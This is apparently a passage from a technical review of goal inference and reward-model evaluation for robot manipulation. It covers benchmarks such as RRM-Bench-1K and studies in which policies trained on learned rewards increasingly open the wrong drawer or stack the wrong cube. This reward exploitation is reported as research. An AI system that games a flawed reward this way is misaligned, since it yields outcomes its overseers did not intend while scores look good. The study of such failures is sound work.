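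The 0.95 posterior for "upper" also comes from comparing only two commands, and the real explanation might be neither. A simple safeguard is to include an agent that moves at random as a third candidate. Its chance of going up three times is 0.5³ = 0.125. With equal priors, the probability of "upper" drops from 0.95 to 0.73, and the probability of random movement is 0.23. Three moves are therefore not very strong evidence for "upper", even though they are strong evidence against "middle".

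More specific rivals are harder to think of in advance. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model steer through small grids to a goal square. In one version, they left a key in the grid but removed the door it would have opened. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Anyone comparing its moves only with possible goal squares would have dismissed those mistakes as noise. In the drawer scene, the obvious rival is "pull whichever drawer is already partly open", which predicts the same movements as "upper". So it is worth checking whether an agent's mistakes tend towards something in particular.

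Errors in the learned action values also carry over into the posterior. If the learned values understate the loss from moving up under "middle" by 0.1, giving 0.054 instead of 0.154, the odds after three moves fall from 20 to 1 to about 5.5 to 1. More episodes from the same position don't correct this, because each one repeats the error.

Even with perfect value estimates and unlimited recordings, it may be impossible to tell which goal an agent is following, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. This is called the identifiability problem. For example, adding the potential-based rewards described earlier changes the reward but not which actions are best. A utility function that is indifferent between all outcomes makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

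In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal from one square to as many as four. The optimal agent's score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. When they searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than its actual goal did. Similarly, a robot told to "open a drawer" that always picks the upper one will seem to be pursuing "open the upper drawer".

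Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this problem has no general solution. One can always describe a goal in more detail, and the same behaviour may fit both descriptions, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. They also object to how MEG treats goals that an agent can't affect. A mouse in a maze without cheese scores 0 however it moves, so a searching mouse gets the same score as a wandering one. In the drawer example, the equivalent would be a cabinet whose drawers are both jammed. No action can succeed, so all actions have the same value, and a robot gets no credit for pulling at the middle handle for the whole episode. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a measure of it only shows how well a particular formal model fits the system.

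That conclusion seems right about goals in general, but it matters less for the narrower question of whether a robot is pursuing "middle" or "upper". An observer can answer that question whenever the two commands favour different actions, without deciding between every possible description of each command. For the jammed cabinet, if the robot has no way of knowing that the drawers are stuck, the observer can compute the values as if the cabinet worked.

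Two descriptions of a goal may still agree in every test and differ later. "Pull the middle handle" and "pull the handle 60 cm above the floor" refer to the same handle on one cabinet but to different handles on a taller one. Arghal and colleagues cite a result by Amin and Singh that an observer who is free to design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly. Real robots meet neither condition. Still, an afternoon spent moving the handles would be enough to rule out the 60 cm explanation.

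## Checking that a reward model tracks the task

A reward model may distinguish between the two drawers and still score an episode incorrectly. If the robot opens the middle drawer and then knocks it shut, a score that stays at 0.8 is wrong from then on, however strongly it depends on the drawer's name. To find such errors, an observer has to compare the score trace with what physically happened, which the most common check doesn't do.

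### A clock gets full marks

The common check is value-order correlation, which measures how closely a model's scores follow the order of frames in successful episodes. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), for example, samples five frames per second from each clean success, computes the rank correlation between frame number and score, and averages the results. A value of 1 means every frame scored higher than the one before it.

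A model whose score rises and falls during a smooth demonstration rightly fails this check. But a model can pass without using the video. Liang and colleagues, whose survey of reward models includes the benchmark RRM-Bench-1K, tested a control that returns only the fraction of time elapsed. Its correlation was 1.000, higher than that of any real model, and its score never fell to reflect a setback.

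Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that the correlation can also penalise a model for scoring progress correctly. Suppose the gripper slips off the middle handle during a successful episode, and a perfect model gives eight frames the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The rank correlation between these scores and time is 0.88, lower than the 1.0 for a score that simply rises with time.

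Smaller setbacks hardly affect the correlation. *UR-VC* (2026) corrects time-based progress scores for a cloth-handling task so that they fall when a slipping grasp wrinkles the cloth again. For 13.4% of test frames, the corrected score was clearly lower about 1.7 seconds later, but the corrected scores still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time.

### What to label and what to measure

A better check takes more work:

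1. Collect episodes with failures, drops and recoveries as well as clean successes.
2. Label the task state throughout each episode, before looking at any scores.
3. Measure separately whether final scores rank finished episodes correctly, whether the score falls when the task state does, and what the score does when the camera misses the decisive event.

RRM-Bench-1K follows this pattern with 1,117 videos of real robots carrying out 52 tasks, recorded by up to three cameras. The robots were running learned policies, so their failures arose naturally.

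Liang and colleagues labeled the task state by splitting each command into units and writing a rule for when each unit keeps its credit. The robot loses credit for an object that must stay in place if it moves the object again, but it keeps credit for a required action once it has done it. Annotators then marked the time of each completion, failed attempt and loss of credit, and a program turned these events into a score over time. The command "open the middle drawer" would need only one unit, which would lose its credit if the drawer slid back below 54 mm.

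In a simulator, the labels can come from the positions of the objects. Schroeder, Biza and colleagues (*ROVER*, 2025) produced 543 videos across 27 tasks by inserting random movements, sometimes followed by a recovery, into expert demonstrations. They computed progress from the distances between the gripper and the object and between the object and its goal. Straight-line distance is misleading when the arm has to go around an obstacle, so they also measured the distance to the next key position in the expert's path.

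For physical robots, it is simpler to label only whether progress rose or fell. A person can easily see that a drawer has slid back, but it is much harder to say whether the task is 35% or 45% complete. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) introduces RoboPulse++, a set of 2,244 intervals from robot recordings that tests whether a model can tell rising progress from falling progress.

The choice of episodes matters as much as the labels. For *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had human operators steer robots through three versions of the same failure. The robot either carries on without correcting its error, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. If the gripper slips off the middle handle, goes back and pulls again, the score should rise only if the drawer then opens. Liu and colleagues found that even models with good progress estimates struggled to recognise successful recoveries.

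RRM-Bench-1K groups its hardest cases into four contrast suites:

| Suite | What it compares | Equivalent for the drawer robot |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | An action that has its effect, and one that only looks right | The gripper pulls and the drawer opens, or the gripper pulls and nothing opens |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The correct object, destination and order, and a violation of one of them | The middle drawer opens, or the upper one does |
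| Persistence/Reversal | A condition that still holds, and one that the robot achieved and then lost | The drawer stays open, or the arm knocks it shut |
| Visibility | A camera view that shows the decisive event, and one that doesn't | The camera has a clear view of the drawers, or the arm is in the way |

### Whether the score falls when it should

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen are specialised reward models, seven are general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and one, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities over fixed answers.

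Scores were compared with labels once per second, excluding seconds in which the label didn't change. Of the 17,381 changes, only 1,702 were falls. A model that always predicts "rising" would therefore be right 90% of the time, so accuracy on falls needs to be reported separately.

Precision is the share of reported falls that were real. Recall is the share of real falls that the model reported. F1 combines the two, and is high only if both are high:

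F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the whole video as input, GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.736 and a recall of 0.244, which gives an F1 of 0.366. A model that always answered "falling" would have a precision of 0.098 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.178.

The table also includes VLAC-CUT and Flora-Rewarder. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VLAC-CUT to cut robot recordings into useful and harmful segments. Flora-Rewarder is a 27-billion-parameter model that grades episodes from 1 to 5.

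| Evaluator | Value-order correlation | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | none reported | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.111 | 0.503 | 0.182 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-CUT | 0.695 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.929 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
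| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |

RoboReward-4B has a respectable correlation of 0.807 but detected only about one fall in 23. Its five grades are too coarse to register most changes, so its score stayed the same in 73% of cases, which the benchmark counts as misses. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol have about five times its F1. When they report a fall they are usually right, but they still miss three quarters of all falls.

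Most of the specialised models have the opposite problem. Their scores fluctuate, and the median model's score fell in a quarter of the seconds in which the task state was rising.

These false falls also affect any statistic computed from a trace. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* defines a recovery ratio as the largest recovery after a trace's biggest drop, divided by the size of that drop. If a score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and then climbs to 0.5, the ratio is 0.75. The scores come from Robo-Dopamine by default, and in RRM-Bench-1K only about one in seven of the falls that its 3-billion-parameter version reported from a single camera was real. The biggest drop in a trace may be more reliable than a typical one, but the ratio could still measure recovery from a setback that didn't happen.

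Precision also depends on how common falls are in the test set. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses 1,800 before-and-after pairs from 816 tasks, split evenly between progress and regression. This balance stops a model from doing well by always answering "rising", but it makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in use. Suppose a model catches 35.5% of falls and wrongly reports a fall in 8% of rises. Its precision would be 0.82 on a balanced set, but 0.33 at the rate of falls in RRM-Bench-1K.

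### Which setbacks the models miss

About half of the 1,702 falls mark the end of a failed attempt. The labelling program gives temporary credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. If a model never gave that credit, its score has no reason to drop when the attempt fails, but the benchmark still counts the unchanged score as a miss. This convention may explain some of the low recall.

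Another 704 falls follow a drop or a failed release, and the general-purpose models detected these much more often than falls in general. Only 54 falls follow a placement at the wrong destination. Given the whole video, the general-purpose models detected at most 6% of those. Robometer detected more, but no specialised model detected more than half.

Another 66 falls come after the robot loses progress it had made, for example by knocking the drawer shut. Robometer caught 55% of these, compared with 26% of all falls. This fits the examples published by Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, in which its progress score drops sharply after the robot drops or spills something. RoboReward caught none, and VLAC-CUT only 15%. But the 66 falls come from just seven executions, so these percentages are rough. An observer who cares about this case should test it by pushing the middle drawer shut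 by hand in a few dozen episodes.

### Results from other benchmarks

Zhai and colleagues' Video Progress Benchmark shows similar results on 3,515 held-out recordings. They asked GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models to estimate completion from frames in chronological order. On expert demonstrations, the value-order correlation was about 0.98. To test whether the models detected declines in progress, they ranked all changes by how much the model's score fell and computed average precision, which is high if the real declines come first. The three models scored between 16% and 22%. The weakest models in the comparison scored about 9%, which is probably close to chance.

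VLAC-CUT reached 39.5%, with the advantage that its training videos were annotated under the same scheme as the test videos. It was also the best specialised model at detecting falls from a single camera in RRM-Bench-1K, so the shared annotation scheme doesn't fully explain its lead.

When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the frames, as GVL does, the three models' average precision on declines fell to between 9% and 11%. The models evidently needed chronological order to recognise setbacks as well as progress.

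Wang and colleagues released ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 episodes in which a robot handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. Annotators marked the frames in which something went wrong, and the target score falls during those frames. This fixes the flaw in value-order correlation, because a model gets credit for lowering its score when the target score falls.

They compared their own model, REMORA, with an earlier one called SARM. On parcels, REMORA's average error was 0.011, compared with 0.018 for SARM. On bottles it was 0.033 against 0.035, but SARM's scores had a higher rank correlation with the targets (0.978 against 0.959). These results are weak evidence of how either model scores setbacks, because only one of the 196 parcel test episodes contains a mistake, and the marked error frames in the bottle data amount to about 3% of the frames with stage labels. A model could miss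 every mistake and still have a low average error, so an observer should compute the error separately for the frames where something goes wrong.

The targets are also partly a matter of convention. During an error, Wang and colleagues let the target fall no faster than it had been rising, so when the robot drops a bottle, the target falls gradually, although the drop takes a fraction of a second.

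### The shelf at 19.6 seconds

In one RRM-Bench-1K episode, a robot has to put books back on a shelf. It completes two of the task's four units. Then, at 19.6 seconds, it sweeps a shelved book and the shelf off the table, and the task-state label drops to 0. A tally of completed actions would have ended at 0.25.

Liang and colleagues plotted the scores of nine evaluators on this episode. Five scores dropped to 0.05 or below when the shelf fell, while Flora-Rewarder's stayed near 0.5. The scores from VLAC-CUT and another specialised model, PRIMO-R1, ended higher than they had been before the fall.

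Value-order correlation would have been a poor basis for choosing a model here. The three models that missed the accident have correlations of 0.915, 0.695 and 0.828. Robo-Dopamine's 3-billion-parameter version has a correlation of 0.324, and its score dropped. But its score had also fluctuated earlier, while the robot was making progress, so someone watching live might well have dismissed the drop as another fluctuation.

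Liang and colleagues picked this episode from executions with many reversals, so five out of nine isn't a typical success rate. They also compared the evaluators on 131 executions in which the task state fell at some point or ended short of completion. Seventeen of the 27 evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than task state on most of these executions. Robometer did so on 75% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol on 39%. The correlations with elapsed time and with task state usually differed little, with a median difference of at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

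### Final scores are more reliable

The same models are much better at comparing finished episodes. In 28 of the tasks, some executions got further than others. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete execution in 85% of these tasks. Flora-Rewarder and Jev 1.14 did so in 75%, and a random choice would be right in 44%. TOPReward did worse than chance, at 38%.

Final scores also work as a filter for fully completed executions, which make up 47% of the whole set. Among the 10% of executions each model scored highest at the end, the fully completed share was 100% for Robometer, 93% for RoboReward and 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol. This test seems to pool all the tasks, so a model could do well partly by giving easy tasks higher scores, which wouldn't help it in the comparison within tasks.

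RoboReward's result is the most striking because RoboReward had the lowest F1 on falls of any specialised model. A model can be nearly useless for detecting when a drawer slides shut and still be good at identifying the episodes in which the drawer ended up open.

This doesn't hold for every model. Liang and colleagues took 34 failed executions from the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites and counted how many scored at least as high as the median fully completed execution of the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-CUT and 56% for TOPReward. VLAC-CUT does poorly on this test even though it leads the single-camera specialised models on falls, while RoboReward shows the opposite pattern.

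Results on the Video Progress Benchmark also show why performance on failures should be reported separately. Given chronological frames, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly classified 86.7% of endings as complete or incomplete, slightly more than VLAC-CUT's 84.3%. But its F1 on the incomplete endings was only 42%, compared with 61% for VLAC-CUT.

Another test keeps the video the same and narrows the command. In 322 cases, the robot had finished the narrower task but was typically only a little over halfway through the full one. The general-purpose models gave the narrower command the higher score in 68–90% of cases. VLAC-CUT did so in 39%, and the four versions of Robo-Dopamine in 29–38%. If our robot had opened the middle drawer but not yet put the cup inside, models like VLAC-CUT and Robo-Dopamine might score it no higher under "open the middle drawer" than under "open the middle drawer and put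 the cup inside".

### Two ways to query the same model

The results for a general-purpose model depend on the type of query. In a pair query, the model receives two frames taken a second apart and outputs +1 if the later one is closer to the goal or −1 if it is further away. In a sequence query, it receives one frame per second from the whole video and gives each a completion score from 0 to 100. The difference between neighbouring scores gives the direction of change.

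| Evaluator and query | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pair | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, pair | 0.264 | 0.331 | 0.294 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequence | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |

By these figures, GPT-6.1 Sol reported roughly 1,850 falls with pair queries, of which about 600 were real. With sequence queries it reported about 560, of which about 415 were real. All seven general-purpose models had higher precision and lower recall with sequence queries than with pair queries.

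The cause isn't certain because a sequence query differs from a pair query in two ways. It gives the model more context, which may smooth out small changes, whether real or spurious. It also lets the model give neighbouring frames the same score, while a pair query makes it choose between better and worse. An observer who must not miss a setback might use pair queries to flag possible setbacks and a sequence query to check them, though Liang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

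Neither pair queries nor sequence queries are better for every purpose. With F1 on rises and F1 on falls weighted equally, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.621 with pair queries, 0.564 with sequence queries and 0.528 with GVL's shuffled frames. GPT-6.1 Sol also scored higher on average with pair queries, but Jev 1.14 scored higher with sequence queries. A report should therefore include the prompt, the query style and the frame rate as well as the model.

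The rest of the prompt should be tested too. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) has models judge 240 intervals from RoboPulse++, half with rising progress and half with falling progress. Each model judges the frames in their normal order, in reverse, and with a sentence from an execution log added. A model that follows the task state should change "falling" to "rising" when the frames are reversed, but it shouldn't change its answer just because the prompt includes a favorable log sentence. The log test matters for our robot if its control software writes "drawer opened" whenever the gripper finishes a pull.

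### When the camera misses the event

The task-state labels in RRM-Bench-1K come from the views that show what happened. A separate label records whether each view gives sufficient, partial or insufficient evidence to judge the task. Of the 1,117 videos, 715 give sufficient evidence, 374 partial and 28 insufficient.

For 347 of the weaker views, the benchmark also has a sufficient view of the same execution, so only the camera differs. Moving to the weaker view lowered the average of the two F1 scores for 24 of the 26 evaluators in this comparison, by up to 0.129.

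In one example, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes the drawer. The front camera shows every step, and Claude Opus 5.5 gives a final score of 1.00 from that view. The wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and misses the placement, and the final score from that view is 0.04. Someone who saw only the wrist-camera score would conclude that the robot had failed, but the score was low because the model had no evidence of success.

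The evaluators' output formats gave them no way to indicate that evidence was missing. Pair queries allow only +1 or −1, sequence queries require a number for every frame, and the specialised models return a score for any input. GPT-6.1 Sol might well recognise a blocked view if asked, but the benchmark didn't include that question.

Another 22 videos show nothing relevant to the task. With pair queries, six of the seven general-purpose models still labeled 55–99% of the changes in these videos "rising". With sequence queries, their scores stayed almost constant, which is about the most sensible response the format allows. But the benchmark counts this as an error, because the task was progressing out of view. Liang and colleagues recommend scoring such views separately.

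*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did give models a way to decline. Each of the 3,325 observations in its Progress-Bench pairs a single picture from partway through a task with a demonstration of the whole task. The model must estimate the task's progress, or answer "N/A" if the picture and the demonstration don't match. Most of the 14 models, an older generation that includes GPT-5, kept giving scores when the right answer was "N/A". Intern3.5-VL-38B often declined, but it also rejected 38% of the answerable cases. A mismatched demonstration is a different problem from a blocked camera, so these results only suggest that an extra answer option may not be enough.

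Progress-Bench also shows that a change of viewpoint can matter a lot when the task is fully visible. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the rank correlation between estimated and true progress was 0.84 when the picture and the demonstration came from the same camera angle, and 0.51 when they didn't. GPT-5 stayed at 0.89, although its errors grew larger. Many of the other models gave the same few answers, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, whatever the picture showed. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with only 3 billion parameters specifically for this task, and its correlation was 0.94 with the same camera angle and 0.89 with different ones.

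More cameras can help. With three synchronised views in a pair query, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine also improved, and extra views more than made up for a poor main one. Flora-Rewarder, which receives the views tiled into a single picture, didn't improve. The choice of main camera also matters. For all seven evaluators tested on 18 recordings, swapping the main camera changed the predicted direction more often than rerunning the model did. For the drawer robot, an observer should therefore score each recording with every camera in the main position and check by hand any episode where the answers differ.

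## High scores for the wrong object and for partial matches

A reward model can have a clear view of the upper drawer opening and still score it as if the command had named that drawer. More cameras can't correct this error. On RRM-Bench-1K, even the best specialised models missed at least half of the placements at a wrong destination, which suggests a similar failure to check the outcome against the command. *CriticHack*, the study behind our running example, tested what happens when a robot trains on such scores, which a benchmark of recordings can't show.

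### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

Luo and colleagues started with a policy trained on demonstrations. In 512 test episodes, it opened the middle drawer 17.2% of the time and the upper one instead 14.1% of the time. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with Robometer's success probability at the end of each episode as the only reward. The policy didn't receive the command, so this reward was its only information about which drawer to open.

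They did five such runs, and five control runs with the same starting policy and training algorithm. The reward in the control runs came from the simulator. It was the final opening of the middle drawer as a fraction of 54 mm, capped at 1. Three further runs used RoboReward-8B. They tested every resulting policy on the same 512 random seeds. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
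|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The 95% intervals are between ±3.4 and ±4.7 points, so wrong-object failures may not have changed in the control runs. These failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every run with Robometer, but by no more than 4.1 points in any control run. Three more runs with each of these two rewards gave similar results. Only the reward differed between the groups, so this is strong evidence that the reward caused the extra failures.

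Judged by success rate alone, the Robometer runs improved, from about 17% to 27%. Robometer's average score also rose, by 0.137.

In a second study, with a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared 2,560 pairs of test episodes from before and after training on Robometer. Most of the new wrong-object failures had been ordinary failures before training. An ordinary failure became a wrong-object failure in 189 pairs, while a success became one in only 45. In another 302 pairs, an ordinary failure became a success. The robot mostly learned to open a drawer where it had previously opened none.

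The effect also appeared on a physical arm, where Luo and colleagues ran the policies without further training, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 10.0% after training on completion and 24.2% after training on Robometer. The size of the 14.2-point gap between the two rewards is uncertain, with an interval from about 4 to 25 points. Success rose under both rewards, from 10.8% to 20.0% with completion and to 17.5% with Robometer.

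### How overall accuracy hides the error

A careful designer would have tested Robometer before training an agent with it, probably by measuring how well it separates successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

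On the starting policy's 512 episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. Against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. (The 58% given earlier for the same comparison also includes episodes from trained policies.)

The two numbers fit together because the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC(all failures) = λ × AUROC(wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(other failures)

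Here λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. With starting rates of 17.2% for success and 14.1% for wrong-object failures, λ is 14.1 / 82.8, or about 0.17. Solving for the last term gives

(0.850 − 0.17 × 0.539) / 0.83 ≈ 0.91

Luo and colleagues directly measured an AUROC of 0.914. Most of the failures are easy cases in which the robot achieves little, and these largely determine the average. If a model scored 0.914 on the 83% of failures that don't involve the wrong object, its overall AUROC here would be 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.76 even if it ranked every wrong-object failure above every success.

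In the second study, Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.813, but its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was 0.372, so it ranked those failures above successes more often than not. Of the 20,992 episodes, 13 of the 16 with the highest scores were wrong-object failures.

Raising the success threshold doesn't necessarily help. The published method for training robots with Robometer ends an episode once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In 4,464 drawer episodes from another experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures crossed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

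### Why training on a score weakens it as evidence

Training on a score makes high-scoring episodes more common, whatever the reason for their high scores. A standard formula describes how much more common. Suppose the training maximises the average score minus β times the policy's distance from its starting point, where distance means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy then reweights the episodes exponentially:

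new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The number β is called the temperature, and a lower temperature means a stronger push towards high scores. Here is an example with invented scores and β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score / 0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 33% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 27% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 40% |

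The last column shows each starting share multiplied by its factor and divided by the total. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both nearly double, and the average score rises from 0.39 to 0.56.

The reward model's scores become worse evidence after a robot trains on them, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The share of failures with the high score rises from 17% to 40%, and the overall AUROC drops from 0.92 to 0.80. An accuracy figure measured before training is therefore out of date afterwards.

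When training pushes the policy only weakly toward higher scores, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all episodes. A failure can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than success. On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes should become more common, and both did.

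When training pushes strongly for a higher score, the highest-scoring outcome displaces the others. Luo and colleagues saw this in a smaller experiment, where training only chose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen policy. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A policy trained on the simulator's completion measure succeeded 54 times but had a lower average Robometer score, 0.62.

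The formula is only approximate for full training, because it can't account for behaviour that the starting policy never showed. The direction of its predictions is more reliable than their size. For the eight Robometer runs, it predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, and the measured changes were 10.0 and 10.2. For another reward, it predicted a 27.7-point gain in success, but the actual gain was 15.5.

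That is still enough for a useful check before training. An observer runs the starting policy once, labels the outcomes, scores the episodes and compares the average score for each outcome. Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine studies, and it was right in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. The check also indicates a problem on real images. In videos of the starting policy on the physical arm, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall. The first two averages come from only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes.

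### A prediction that depended on two cubes

In the most convincing test of the rule, which used a different task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so the alternative to stacking the target was stacking the decoy. The scores for these two outcomes are therefore the ones to compare, and the average over all episodes doesn't matter.

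Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was. With a near-red decoy in that position, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on these scores would increase wrong-object stacks. Over three runs, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them.

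After they swapped the cubes, the rule predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero under the same reward model. The rule also predicted no increase for a third setup, which mixed near-red and blue decoys, and there was none. Success reached at least 84% in both the swapped and mixed setups.

Swapping two cubes reversed the result, which is strong evidence for the explanation. The test also shows that an observer can't use the rule reliably without knowing which outcomes compete. With the cubes swapped, wrong-object stacks still scored above the overall average (0.52 against 0.34), so the version of the rule that works for drawers would have given the wrong prediction.

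### A second opinion may repeat the mistake

Checking with a second reward model would not have caught the wrong-object failures here. RoboReward-8B gave them the same average score as successes, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training on it had much the same effect as training on Robometer.

*TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives an example with more models. The command was to put an onion in a pot, but the robot left the onion on the table and placed an egg on the pot. On a scale from 1 to 5, RoboReward's smaller version gave this a 4. Its larger version and two general-purpose Qwen3-VL models each gave it a 5. *TrustRoboReward*'s own model gave it a 1, so the error is avoidable, at least in this hand-picked case.

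The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent models would be, because RoboReward and Robometer are both fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL. A second model is most useful when it has a different origin, and even then an observer should test it on known wrong-object failures.

A reward model can outperform another on this kind of error and still make it. Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, found that RoboReward often gave top scores to a physical robot that picked up the wrong object. Training with RoboReward raised success on one task from 20% to 55%, while training with Robometer raised it to 85%. Luo and colleagues then found the same kind of error in Robometer. The two-by-two test, with reference episodes for each drawer, would have revealed the error in both models.

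### Putting the other drawers back

Luo and colleagues' fix removes the credit a robot gets for moving objects the command doesn't name. After each episode, they return the simulator to each of the eight moments shown in the frames that Robometer receives. At each moment, they put the upper and lower drawers back in their starting positions, leave the arm and the middle drawer where they are, and render the frame again. Robometer then scores the edited frames against the original command.

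On the starting policy's episodes, this edit lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes. An observer could use the same edit to check a score, since a large drop means much of the score came from objects the command didn't name.

Three training runs with the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points. Training on the simulator's own measure gave almost the same results. On the physical arm, the resulting policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking setup where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

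Two controls help to explain why it works. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back led to many more wrong-object failures, so the benefit comes from the reset rather than the new rendering. Training with a simpler rule, which cancelled the reward if any other drawer moved by more than 1 mm, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the original 88 successes.

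Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects named in the command. It therefore helps a physical robot only if training starts in simulation.

Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled episodes and used its output as the reward in the second study. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures didn't increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score made no detectable difference.

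### Partly matched instructions

Opening the upper drawer partly matches "open the middle drawer", since the action and the type of object are right. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) studied more generally what happens when agents earn reward for partial matches.

The experiments used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The reward rules were written by hand and had access to the game's internal state, so that errors in a learned model couldn't affect the result. Each room had a list of instructions, such as climbing a ladder, grabbing a key and walking to a door. All the agents below also received a bonus for reaching new states. The learning score is the average number of wins per training episode.

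| Language reward | Learning score | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full matches only, in order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Also half reward for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Partial matches rewarded in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

A full match always earned more in total than a partial one, so in theory the agents would eventually have learned the whole task, but many got stuck. Under the last rule, agents kept following the final instruction, which was to walk to the door, without the key that opens it. A learned reward model did about as badly, with a learning score of 0.069.

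Huang and colleagues argue that earlier studies made language rewards look good by comparing them with weak agents. Without the bonus for new states, agents with no language reward never reached the goal, but agents with the full-match reward reached it in every run. With the bonus, the full-match reward added little. The evidence comes from three rooms of one game, and in the easiest room, agents with a language reward learned faster than those without.

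### False positives from similarity scores

CLIP-style reward models are especially prone to giving partial matches high scores. In a follow-up, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction and played the behaviour backwards, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two steps or cut one step out. These altered pairs should have scored low, but their similarity stayed high.

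They then trained agents on these scores in three games. Performance is a combined success rate over all the steps of a task:

| Reward added to the task's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Similarity, latest frame only | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, recent behaviour | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

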